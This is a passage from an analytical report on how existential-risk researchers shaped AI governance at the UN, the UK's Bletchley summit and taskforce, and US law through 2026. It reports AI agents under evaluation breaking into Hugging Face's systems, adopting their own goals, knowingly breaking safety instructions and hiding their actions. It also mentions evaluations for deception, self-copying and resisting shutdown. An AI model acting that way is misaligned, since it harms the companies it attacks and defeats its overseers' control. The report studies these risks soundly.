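The members also doubted that AI could have anything like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Nuclear material is scarce and states control much of it, whereas AI is spread across companies and countries and is easy to hide. That is true of most AI, but less so of the largest training runs, which need huge numbers of specialized chips in data centers that are hard to conceal. Avin and Belfield had suggested monitoring such hardware to the EU's expert group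 in early 2019.

### The seven recommendations

None of the seven recommendations is mainly about catastrophic risk. The scientific panel and the policy dialogue are the most relevant because they could at least alert governments to a new danger.

| Recommendation | Relevance to catastrophic risk | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. International scientific panel | Could report on new risks and study when an agency would be needed | Created, and publishing |
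| 2. Policy dialogue, twice a year | Governments could share incidents that had overwhelmed them | First session held, second due ten months later |
| 3. Exchange for technical standards | Indirect, through common ways to test AI | Standards bodies run a shared database |
| 4. Network for building capacity | Slight, through training for officials | Guterres still preparing proposals in July 2026 |
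| 5. Global fund for AI | Slight, since it could pay for safety-testing tools | No fund on the scale proposed |
| 6. Framework for training data | Very little | A UN working group is discussing data governance generally |
| 7. AI office in the UN Secretariat | Would support the panel, and compare countries' risk thresholds | An office for digital and emerging technologies opened in January 2025 |

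### Why development came first

Three of the seven recommendations are about giving poorer countries the skills, computing power and data to use AI. As evidence for this priority, the members looked at seven prominent international efforts on AI outside the UN, including the OECD's principles and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration. Seven rich countries had joined all of them and 118 countries had joined none, according to the United Nations' *UN Secretary-General’s High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024). None of the 100 most powerful computing clusters able to train large AI models was in a developing country, and some 2.6 billion people had no internet access in 2023.

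The case for this priority starts with people who are worse off today. The members worried about "missed uses" of AI as well as misuse. For instance, hundreds of millions of children lack a decent education, and they lose out if fears about data privacy keep a good tutoring program from them.

Another argument concerns consent, since a government has less reason to enforce a rule it had no part in writing. The nuclear agency's founding bargain won consent by giving countries help with nuclear medicine and power in return for accepting inspections. A fund for AI could one day be part of a similar deal, and spending on development would then also help with safety.

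There were also political reasons for this emphasis. Developing countries wanted it, and they hold most of the votes in the General Assembly, where 134 of them negotiate as a bloc. They weren't alone. In its comments on the interim report, the US government listed progress on the Sustainable Development Goals first among the positions that member states shared.

Inclusion matters more for some dangers than for others. Someone in a country outside every agreement could use a freely available model to make a biological weapon, so each missing country leaves a gap. For loss of control over frontier AI, the 118 countries outside every agreement matter much less, since nearly all the leading developers are in the United States and China. A fair and inclusive UN process can't do much about that risk unless those two governments want it to.

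### What the panel and the Dialogue have done

Governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, an annex to the Pact, on 22 September 2024, committing themselves to a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The advisory body's final report can't have been the source of these ideas, because it came out only three days earlier and the Compact's first draft, from that April, already contained both. The interim report may have been the source, since it had called for regular expert assessments modelled on the UN's climate panel.

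The centers played a small part in this. The Future of Life Institute gathered 41 people from 25 organizations to write recommendations for the Global Digital Compact, but governments, companies and universities had for years been discussing an AI panel modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. France and Canada announced plans for one in 2018.

The General Assembly established both bodies in August 2025. It limited the panel to non-military uses of AI and asked it to inform policy without prescribing any. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel's chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace laureate.

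The panel's preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, covers seven areas, including the economy, human rights and child safety, so catastrophic risk is only part of it. But Bengio emphasized that risk in a statement reported in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). He pointed to growing evidence of deceptive behavior by AI and warned that science can't guarantee that more capable systems won't cause catastrophic harm, either on their own or through malicious use. News headlines repeated the warning, as in Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026).

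Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train the models, and expects this to carry over into policy. It's a reasonable worry about any discussion of AI "escaping", since companies decide what to build and how well to guard it.

The panel's next publication was more specific. In summer 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel released a study of the incident on 21 September. The panel found that three conditions for loss of control had come together outside a laboratory: an unintended goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it.

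The panel drew an ordinary lesson, that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, and a more worrying one, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It didn't predict a severe loss of control, but it didn't find the uncertainty reassuring either. It also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, diplomats' term for threats that states must face together. These conclusions go well beyond the 2024 report, and the panel answered part of Salvaggio's objection by examining the conduct of a named company.

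It is hard to say how much of this comes from the existential-risk centers. Bengio signed FLI's pause letter and shares many of the field's concerns, but he is also one of the world's most cited scientists and would have been a strong candidate for the panel even if FLI had never existed. The incident probably did more than any earlier advocacy to persuade members from so many countries to publish such a study.

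Governments have been slower than the scientists to take up catastrophic risk. The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, after more than 1,500 written submissions. Safe and trustworthy AI was one of its four themes, alongside opportunities, unequal access and human rights (United Nations, 2026). Governments and others use the Dialogue to discuss cooperation and share what has worked, but it can't bind anyone. The second session is scheduled for May 2027 in New York, according to Fudan University.

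In 2024 the advisory body named the prospect of uncontrollable AI as a reason to consider an international agency. Two years later the UN's scientists found that stopping one incident did not guarantee that people could reliably control AI agents. That finding arguably meets the advisory body's condition for considering an agency, but UN members have not begun negotiating one, and the United States opposed even the appointment of the scientists.

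## Did existential-risk researchers shape the UK Frontier AI Taskforce and the Bletchley summit?

In 2023, British ministers went from barely mentioning extreme risks from AI to hosting the first international summit about them in just over seven months. Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, advised the government on these risks that year. Existential-risk researchers had been raising them in Parliament since at least 2016, so their warnings alone can't explain the timing.

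### How the government's position changed in 2023

On 29 March the government published a white paper (a formal policy statement) on regulating AI. Ministers proposed that existing regulators apply five broad principles in their own sectors, such as medicine or finance, with no new law or regulator. Existential risk came up only in passing, as an example of an unlikely but severe risk for officials to monitor.

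Computer Weekly reports that in April ministers announced a publicly funded £100 million taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. At first they mainly wanted it to help Britain build and adopt such models.

The warnings became much more prominent in May. At the start of the month Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers. On 24 May Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Downing Street's account mentioned existential threats. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the same three companies signed it. Sunak assured the public that the government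 was looking at the issue very carefully.

Sunak announced the summit on 7 June. Later that month Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the taskforce. In an April essay in the *Financial Times*, Hogarth had called for a slowdown in the race to build "God-like AI". The UK government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, said he would report directly to the Prime Minister and described safety research as the taskforce's job.

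The main change therefore took place between late April and mid-June. In September the government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce. According to a ministerial statement on the UK Parliament website, the money had been meant to help the UK "adopt the next generation of safe AI", while the new name reflected the taskforce's role in evaluating threats to public safety and global security.

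By the autumn, officials were using the centers' language. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) said that "we are at a crossroads in human history". The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, which recognized that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". According to the UK government, participants singled out misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability as particularly pressing. The declaration committed countries to study the risks together but didn't bind any company or government to specific action.

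Ministers' views on regulation changed much less. In October Sunak was still saying that the UK would not rush to regulate.

### Which people came from the centers?

Hogarth named the taskforce's advisers, recruits and partners in a September progress report, the UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), and in a second report seven weeks later. Three other official documents from that autumn list the people who helped with the summit papers and the organizations that attended the summit.

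| Official list | From the centers | Others |
|---|---|---|
| First seven taskforce advisers | None described as such | Bengio, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, the head of the intelligence agency GCHQ |
| Senior taskforce researchers | Jade Leung, formerly of GovAI at FHI; David Krueger, once an intern at FHI | Yarin Gal of Oxford; Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on AI's social harms |
| Eleven taskforce partners | None | The Center for AI Safety, RAND, Apollo Research and eight more |
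| Eight reviewers of the main summit paper | None | Bengio, Christiano, and Arvind Narayanan, a well-known skeptic of AI hype |
| 50 experts thanked by name in the paper on future risks | Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield of CSER; Anton Korinek of GovAI | Seven people from Google DeepMind, and Hinton |
| 46 academic and civil-society bodies at the summit | CLTR, GovAI and FLI | The Royal Society, Mozilla, the AI Now Institute |

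The centers had access, but they were a small minority on every list. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) guest list doesn't include FHI, CSER or the University of Cambridge. But it lists organizations rather than people, so a guest who had moved from a center to a company would appear under the company.

The taskforce relied more on newer technical organizations that test AI models or try to make them safe. The researchers Hogarth had hired by September included people from Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. Many people in these groups share the older centers' worry about extinction. If the Center for AI Safety counts as an existential-risk center, the field deserves considerably more credit, because the center wrote the May statement and then became a partner of the taskforce.

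Jade Leung is the most important case. The UK government's second *Frontier AI Taskforce* report (2023) announced Leung's arrival from OpenAI and recommended Leung's Oxford doctoral thesis on AI governance, but did not mention Leung's earlier work at FHI. According to the AI Safety Institute (2024), Leung was chief technology officer of the taskforce's successor by May 2024. In 2025 Leung also became the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. Few people trained at any of the centers have had as much influence on a government. But Leung had spent the years before the appointment at OpenAI, so it is also evidence of how much the government depended on AI companies for expertise.

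### Which ideas came from the centers?

The taskforce's main job was to find out whether a model could do dangerous things before someone used it to do them. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023) is the clearest earlier statement of this idea. It proposed testing whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, deceiving people, helping to make weapons or copying itself to other computers, and whether it tends to use such capabilities harmfully, for instance by resisting shutdown. It also suggested that, as a rule of thumb, developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it pursued the wrong goals.

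Shevlane and colleagues wanted test results to affect companies' decisions. They proposed that a company test smaller models before a large training run, test again during the run, and delay or pause it if the results were worrying enough. The company would also let outside researchers and auditors examine the model, and would release it gradually.

Ten of the 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind and only four at GovAI, CLTR or Cambridge. These affiliations understate the centers' role because several authors at companies had started out at the centers. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe came to DeepMind from GovAI, and Sebastian Farquhar had led the Global Priorities Project's report for Finland. Four authors later worked with or advised the taskforce: Leung, Bengio, Christiano and Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project.

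A second paper, *Frontier AI Regulation*, came out in July 2023, with Markus Anderljung of GovAI as lead author. It discussed licenses that a government could require before a company released a frontier model, or even before it trained one. The argument for licensing training as well as release was that someone could steal or leak a model before its release. *Frontier AI Regulation* said licenses might be excessive for the models of 2023, but justified if later ones posed severe enough risks.

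| Idea | Researchers' papers, May to July 2023 | Government papers and summit, autumn 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | The central proposal | The taskforce's main job |
| Outside testers | Independent researchers and auditors, perhaps with a legal minimum testing time | Voluntary access for government testers |
| Acting on the results | Delay or pause training, restrict release | Companies set risk thresholds and responses in advance |
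| Licenses | Possible for training and release if risks became severe | Not adopted |

The UK government's advice to companies, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, came closest to the researchers' proposals. It lists nine practices, starting with "responsible capability scaling". According to *UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology publishes paper on emerging processes*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, companies should define in advance how much risk is too much, link those thresholds to "dangerous capabilities", and let outsiders test their models.

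That phrase is weak evidence of the centers' influence, because by the autumn AI companies were using it too. Anthropic had published a policy in September that tied its safety measures to what its models could do, and ARC Evals, a testing group that had worked with Anthropic and OpenAI, was promoting the same approach. Officials could have taken the idea from any of them.

The main discussion paper, the UK government's *Frontier AI*, cites Shevlane and colleagues on the limits of testing. Its section on competition between developers cites a model of an AI race that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman wrote at FHI. But officials didn't adopt the centers' priorities. They described the "overarching risk" as a loss of trust in AI that would deny people its benefits, and they called a catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

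Officials came closest to the centers' main concern in the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023). They couldn't rule out that future AI might pose an existential threat, which they defined as human extinction or the collapse of society, but added that many experts thought this "highly unlikely". The government's standard probability scale, included in the same document, defines "highly unlikely" as 10–20%. A 10–20% chance of human extinction would be an emergency, so officials were probably using the phrase in its ordinary sense.

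### Other explanations for the government's change of mind

ChatGPT made politicians everywhere interested in AI, but it doesn't explain what they did about it. The EU, for example, responded by rewriting a draft law.

Sunak's ambitions explain the summit better than the influence of existential-risk researchers does. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) quotes his wish to make Britain the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation". At a Chatham House event a week before the summit, a speaker described the UK as outside the main power blocs and seeking a role in governing AI. The United States had most of the leading companies, and the EU was writing the rules. Britain had Google DeepMind's headquarters, strong universities and intelligence agencies, and nobody else was yet testing models on behalf of a government. Sunak would have had good reason to choose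 safety testing even if no existential-risk center had suggested it.

The companies also had something to gain from persuading ministers that only the most advanced models were dangerous. They might then avoid rules for everything else, or get rules that smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow. Officials noted in the paper on future risks that many experts who said human-level AI was close had a commercial interest in saying so. The outcome suited the companies, which promised access to their models without any legal duty to provide it. But commercial interest can't be the whole explanation, because Hinton had left Google to give the same warning, and Bengio worked at a university.

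The scientists' warnings fit the timing best. Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement both fell in the weeks when the taskforce's purpose changed. The paper by Shevlane and colleagues also came out then, but it seems unlikely that a technical paper influenced a prime minister so quickly. *Frontier AI Regulation* appeared after the change, so it can't have caused it.

Officials give the centers little direct credit in their accounts. In his first report, Hogarth singles out Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a doctorate to join the technology department in April and was its only frontier AI researcher when Hogarth arrived in June. Hogarth writes that Rajkumar "materially influenced" many of the government's efforts on AI safety. In the second report, he thanks a network of unnamed researchers who had urged colleagues to join and had promoted the taskforce to company leaders. The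 reports were partly recruitment advertisements, so they are not a full record of who persuaded whom.

The evidence suggests that the government would probably have done something prominent about AI in 2023 even without the centers, because ChatGPT and the scientists had opened what John Kingdon calls a policy window. The centers probably had more influence on what the Taskforce did, because they had spent years developing ideas about AI governance and training people who understood them. Some of those people then worked for AI companies, so the centers' influence cannot be fully separated from the companies'.

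The size of the government's funding also counts against giving the centers most of the credit. The plan Toby Ord sent to the House of Lords covered all extreme risks and would have cost £8.26 million a year. About two years later, the government gave £100 million to AI alone.

### Did extreme risk crowd out present harms?

Many critics thought the government had chosen the wrong problem. Just before the summit, more than 100 trade unions, rights groups and academics wrote to Sunak, calling the summit a missed opportunity dominated by big technology companies and speculative dangers. They wanted attention for people already losing jobs or facing biased decisions because of algorithms. Byline Times (2023) complained that the government wouldn't reveal who was attending. Officials published the list of organizations on 31 October, the day before the summit, which left those excluded little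 time to respond.

The government could reply that its discussion paper covered bias, disinformation and the labor market as well as loss of control. The taskforce prepared demonstrations for the summit on societal harm as well as misuse, loss of control and unpredictable progress. The guest list included the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, both prominent critics of the harm existing systems cause. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, defended the summit on more practical grounds, arguing in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* that the alternative was "nothing at all" rather than a better event.

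These replies are more convincing about the summit than about the permanent body that followed. Hogarth had hired Chowdhury in October 2023 partly to develop its work on societal impacts. A few months later, the AI Safety Institute announced that Chowdhury would not continue as a research director and that they would find other ways to collaborate. Krueger, whose concerns were closer to those of the centers, returned to academia at the same time, so the departures don't prove that the institute was neglecting social harms. Clearer evidence came in February 2025, when the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and ministers specified that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

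The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee took up the criticism in a February 2024 report on large language models. According to SCL, a society for technology lawyers, the committee found that the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety. The peers considered fears for human existence exaggerated and a possible distraction from more immediate problems, such as cyberattacks, child abuse material and the use of copyrighted work without payment. They also warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which large companies shape the rules for their own benefit.

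Yet the committee also thought catastrophic risks could not be ruled out, because dangerous capabilities might spread quickly and without warning. It called for mandatory safety tests for high-risk models, which was more than the government had been willing to require. So peers who thought the centers were exaggerating still supported one of their researchers' proposals.

It's hard to show that work on extreme risk took money from anything else. The £100 million predated the change of emphasis, and without that change much of it would probably have gone to building and adopting British AI rather than to fighting discrimination. The critics had a stronger case about political attention, which is scarcer than money, because ministers spent months on a summit about future models while regulators got no new powers over existing ones.

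### What lasted after Bletchley

On the second day of the summit, Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan told the chair of the same Lords committee that the taskforce would become a permanent body. *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023) described the new AI Safety Institute, which Sunak had announced a week earlier. Participating governments also agreed to work towards shared methods of testing frontier models.

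Hogarth measured the new body's growth by adding up its researchers' years of experience with frontier AI. The total rose from 3 in June 2023 to 50 in September, 150 in October and 168 the following January. This hiring doesn't show that the body made anyone safer, but it does show that it had become a real organization. In 2025 it had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff.

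Labour kept the institute after winning the July 2024 election, and its ministers praised their predecessors for founding it. By January 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 models, and ministers told Parliament that companies had used the results to strengthen their safeguards. It was also coordinating a network of government testing bodies from ten members, including the United States, the EU and Kenya, and distributing up to £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI under human control. That funding is close to what FHI's researchers had wanted for a decade.

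Governments at Bletchley also asked Bengio to lead a review of the scientific evidence on advanced AI, which became the International AI Safety Report. About 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated advisers. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. The report covers loss of control alongside misuse, unreliable systems and effects on jobs, and sets out disagreements rather than recommending particular policies. It gives officials a common summary of the evidence, which they didn't have in early 2023, but they have no duty to act on it.

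Existential-risk researchers had helped to interest governments in the summits, but they couldn't control the agenda, and the later summits moved away from the original subject. At Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to stop developing or releasing a model if they couldn't keep its risks below a set threshold. This was the closest any summit came to the proposals of Shevlane and colleagues. France's "AI Action Summit", held in Paris in February 2025, put much more emphasis on investment and economic opportunity. The UK declined to sign the Paris declaration, partly because ministers thought it said too little about national security. India hosted the "AI Impact Summit" in Delhi in February 2026.

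### The missing law and the 2026 Lords debates

Most obviously, no legislation followed. Labour had promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and the new government repeated a version of the promise in that July's King's Speech, which set out its plans. In two debates in January 2026, peers asked what had happened to the promise.

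On 8 January the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax called a debate on a warning by the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence service, about AI systems that might evade human control. According to Hansard (2026), the official record, he wanted public recognition that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) threatened human extinction, a ban on developing it in Britain, and an international agreement to prohibit it. Several speakers quoted the 2023 extinction statement. Fairfax and others thanked ControlAI, a campaign group, for its help. None of the speakers mentioned FHI, CSER or CLTR.

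Lord Leong replied for the government that existing regulators should regulate most AI where people use it. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, asked whether this let the developers of general AI escape regulation. Leong answered that the government was still working out at which level to regulate, and that it would be "very difficult" for one bill to cover everything. That was a weak answer, because Labour had promised a bill covering only a few companies.

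On 29 January Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, asked about plans for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. Ten people spoke before the minister did, according to Hansard (2026). Roughly half favored a ban or pause, and the rest thought either unworkable or unwise.

Hunt pointed out that countries had agreed treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons in equally tense times. Lord Markham, a Conservative, objected that AI is easier to hide than a nuclear program, much as the UN's advisory body had argued. He added that a one-sided pause would help North Korea or terrorists develop advanced AI first. In the earlier debate, Lord Goldsmith had suggested monitoring the chips and data centers that the most advanced systems need. This would work less well if methods that need less computing power could match those systems.

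Lord Tarassenko, an engineer who had contributed to the government's 2023 paper on future risks, also thought a moratorium would be unenforceable. As a smaller step, he asked the government to consult on legislation that would give the AI Security Institute a legal basis and require companies to open their models to it. At the time, the institute's testing depended on voluntary agreements.

Baroness Lloyd, the minister, neither accepted nor rejected a moratorium. She said the government was prepared to take further action on AI, but she could not speculate about legislation before ministers announced it. She described the institute's work on systems that might evade human control, then turned to investment, data centers and skills. Clement-Jones complained that there was no consultation or draft bill 18 months after the promise of binding regulation.

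As of December 2026, Britain still appears to have no law aimed specifically at frontier AI developers. The institute can test a model and warn about it, but it depends on the company to provide access and act on the warning.

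## Did the work reach law in the United States?

The US Congress wrote a definition of existential risk into law, whereas Britain relied on strategies and voluntary agreements. The two senior members of the Senate's homeland security committee, Republican Rob Portman and Democrat Gary Peters, introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in June 2022. That December, Congress included a revised version in the annual defense law, which runs to well over a thousand pages. Legislators often attach small bills to this law because it passes every year. The act could therefore pass as long as nobody powerful objected, even if most members had not thought about human extinction.

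### What the act requires

The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". Like Cambridge's page for donors, this definition leaves out permanent collapse. The code defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Congress set no minimum number of deaths, so it's unclear whether Covid-19 would count.

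The act also defines "global catastrophic and existential threats", but much more loosely. The definition includes threats that could cause the systemic failure of critical infrastructure, even if the failure is not global, so a long national blackout might qualify. In the Senate committee's version of the bill, published by the U.S. Congress, a threat had to be capable of harming or destroying civilization worldwide or causing extinction. The final definition is further from the centers' subject and closer to the ordinary work of the Department of Homeland Security.

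The main duties fall on the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA):

- They must coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk with 16 sets of senior officials, from the Pentagon to NASA.
- The Secretary must report to four congressional committees by December 2023 and every ten years after that. The report has to include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, a list of threats that includes very unlikely ones, and a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall in the next ten.
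- Officials must add an annex to each federal emergency plan, explaining how the government would meet civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe, even if much of the country's infrastructure stopped working for a long time. They then have to test the strategy in a national exercise.

The annexes could do the most for survivors, but they cover "catastrophic incidents", which the act defines by mass casualties, evacuations or severe disruption "in an area". A very bad hurricane could meet that definition. The act's definition of existential risk mainly affects the contents of a report due once a decade.

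The original bill had given the job to the President, according to a comment on a post by Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a research group that recommended similar laws for Spanish-speaking countries. Moving the job to the Secretary of Homeland Security probably weakened the act, because the President can order the Pentagon and the Department of Energy to help, while the Secretary has to ask them as an equal. The sections on the assessment and the report create no new office and set aside no money.

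### Who wrote it?

American bills name their sponsors but not the aides and legislative lawyers who draft them, so the wording has to serve as evidence.

Two features of the act resemble the centers' work. Its list of example threats (pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, abrupt climate change and emerging technologies) is close to the one in Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. The act also requires an estimate of cumulative risk, similar to the single figure Ord had published for the century. Emergency planners usually rank hazards one at a time.

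But anyone listing global disasters would include most of those threats, and a drafter working closely from Ord would probably have kept permanent collapse in the definition. The field's terms, such as "existential risk", were also widely used by 2022. The drafters had probably read some existential-risk research, but the wording can't show whether a researcher helped them or whether the ideas came through congressional staff, some of whom are funded by donors.

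### RAND's assessment

Homeland Security's science directorate and FEMA assigned the assessment to a federally funded research center run by RAND, a large American policy institute. Willis, Narayanan and 17 colleagues wrote it. RAND presented it to the public in a newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk*, on 31 October 2024, about ten months after the report to Congress was due. RAND's president at the time, Jason Matheny, had once worked at FHI and had written an early paper on reducing the risk of human extinction. That is a real link to the field, but Homeland Security regularly sends research to this center and would have had little reason to look elsewhere.

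The team covered six risks: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. Congress had asked about "emerging technologies" in general, but the team singled out AI and included engineered germs under pandemics.

The team worked mainly from existing research, comparing academic accounts of existential risk with those of policy institutions. They then considered how likely each disaster was, how bad it could be, and how the risk might change over the next decade. They concluded that global catastrophic risk had been growing and would probably keep growing, mostly because of human activity. The danger from supervolcanoes, by contrast, stays about the same. AI was among the hardest risks to assess, partly because it could make other disasters, such as pandemics and nuclear war, more likely. The team recommended more federal research, better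 planning and more international cooperation.

The assessment matters mainly because a government department had to commission it. Its findings would not have surprised anyone at FHI or CSER. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, attributes the assessment to the Department of Homeland Security, but RAND (2024) included a notice that the results don't necessarily reflect the department's opinion or policy. The department could therefore satisfy Congress without agreeing with any of the findings.

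### What was still in force in 2026

The duty to assess global catastrophic risk was still in the U.S. Code in May 2026, under the title *Assessment of global catastrophic risk*. But the law sets a ten-year cycle that started in December 2023, so no new report is due until December 2033. The act also directs officials to consult the head of the U.S. Agency for International Development, most of which the government shut down in 2025.

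RAND's report shows that officials carried out the assessment once, but it isn't evidence either way about the annexes or the exercise. To show that those parts of the act became a working program, FEMA would need to point to finished annexes, a completed exercise and changes made as a result of the exercise.

In March 2025 President Trump ordered officials to develop a National Risk Register. It shares its name with the British register but concerns risks to national infrastructure, and the order was about giving states and cities more responsibility for preparedness. British ministers had no statutory definition of existential risk when they lengthened the time horizon of their risk assessment and published a fuller register. A definition may help an official who already wants to act, but it doesn't provide staff, money or a near-term deadline.

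### Advice to Congress on AI

After ChatGPT's release, Congress heard from existential-risk researchers far more often. In July 2023 Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, both allies of FLI, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Russell wanted regulators to be able to take an AI system off the market for violations such as breaking into other computers, copying itself or helping terrorists make biological weapons.

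That autumn Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed forums on AI. FLI's Max Tegmark attended one on innovation, and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute attended another on "doomsday scenarios". The institute, a Californian group, has warned about extinction from AI for two decades. In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a plan for AI policy. Their firmest request was for at least $32 billion a year for civilian AI research, and they left most questions of regulation to committees.

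FLI also worked through other organizations. In May 2026 the Federation of American Scientists (2026) announced the end of an 18-month project with FLI, which had produced meetings and reports on how AI affects biosecurity, cybersecurity and other global risks. This work may be useful, but the meetings and reports are not evidence of an effect on policy.

State governments have gone further than Congress. In California, outside groups can formally sponsor a bill, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety did so in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2025 he signed a milder successor, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes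 more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which is far smaller than the disasters that existential-risk researchers focus on. Companies had to start complying in January 2026. SB 53 is probably the best American example of existential-risk advocacy contributing to a law with immediate practical duties.

### The ban on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, a one-sentence call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Early signatories included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who had been President Obama's national security adviser. The statement has since gathered more than 70,000 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition.

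The following March, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt the construction of data centers until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI. The findings at the start of the bill quote FLI's 2023 pause letter and its 2025 statement word for word, and credit the 2025 statement to Hinton, Bengio and other technology leaders. These quotations are stronger textual evidence of influence than anything in the 2022 act. But findings only explain why the sponsors want a law, and the Senate sent the bill to a committee.

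In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a broader bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It resembles FLI's statement more in its aim than in its terms.

| | FLI statement, 2025 | Sanders–Casar bill, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | AI that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment |
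| Scope of the ban | Development | Development and deployment, including of systems with a single "precursor" trait |
| End of the ban | After broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support | Permanent |
| Other AI | Not covered | A pause on the most advanced systems until a new federal department has staff and rules |
| Penalties | None proposed | Up to 20 years in prison |

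The sponsors' threshold is much lower than FLI's. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, set it lower still, covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Some 2026 models would arguably have met that description. But FLI wanted scientists and the public to be satisfied before anyone lifted the ban, while the sponsors would end their pause on other advanced AI once a department was ready to regulate it.

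Sanders had quoted FLI's statement in March, so it probably helped put a ban on his agenda. His office gave other reasons in its announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. It described recent cases in which AI agents escaped their developers' control and hacked into other companies, and accused AI companies of failing to keep their promises to stop if their systems became too dangerous. The incidents are enough to explain the bill's timing.

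The precursor traits would matter most in practice, because a system with any one of the six would be illegal. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), they include a system's ability to deceive humans, modify its own functions, or help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Another is the ability to automate or "greatly accelerate" AI research. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Del Schlangen points out that the sponsors had described existing models as able to automate such research. On that reading, the bill would immediately outlaw today's leading models without anyone having to decide whether they were superintelligent.

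The objection is sound, though the sponsors might accept the consequence, since they want to stop advanced development anyway. A regulator would still have trouble applying the wording. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's use in research. The regulator would have to decide whether doubling the pace counts as "greatly" accelerating it, which tasks to measure, and what to compare them with. The pause is easier to apply. It covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a measurable threshold also used in the EU's AI Act (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

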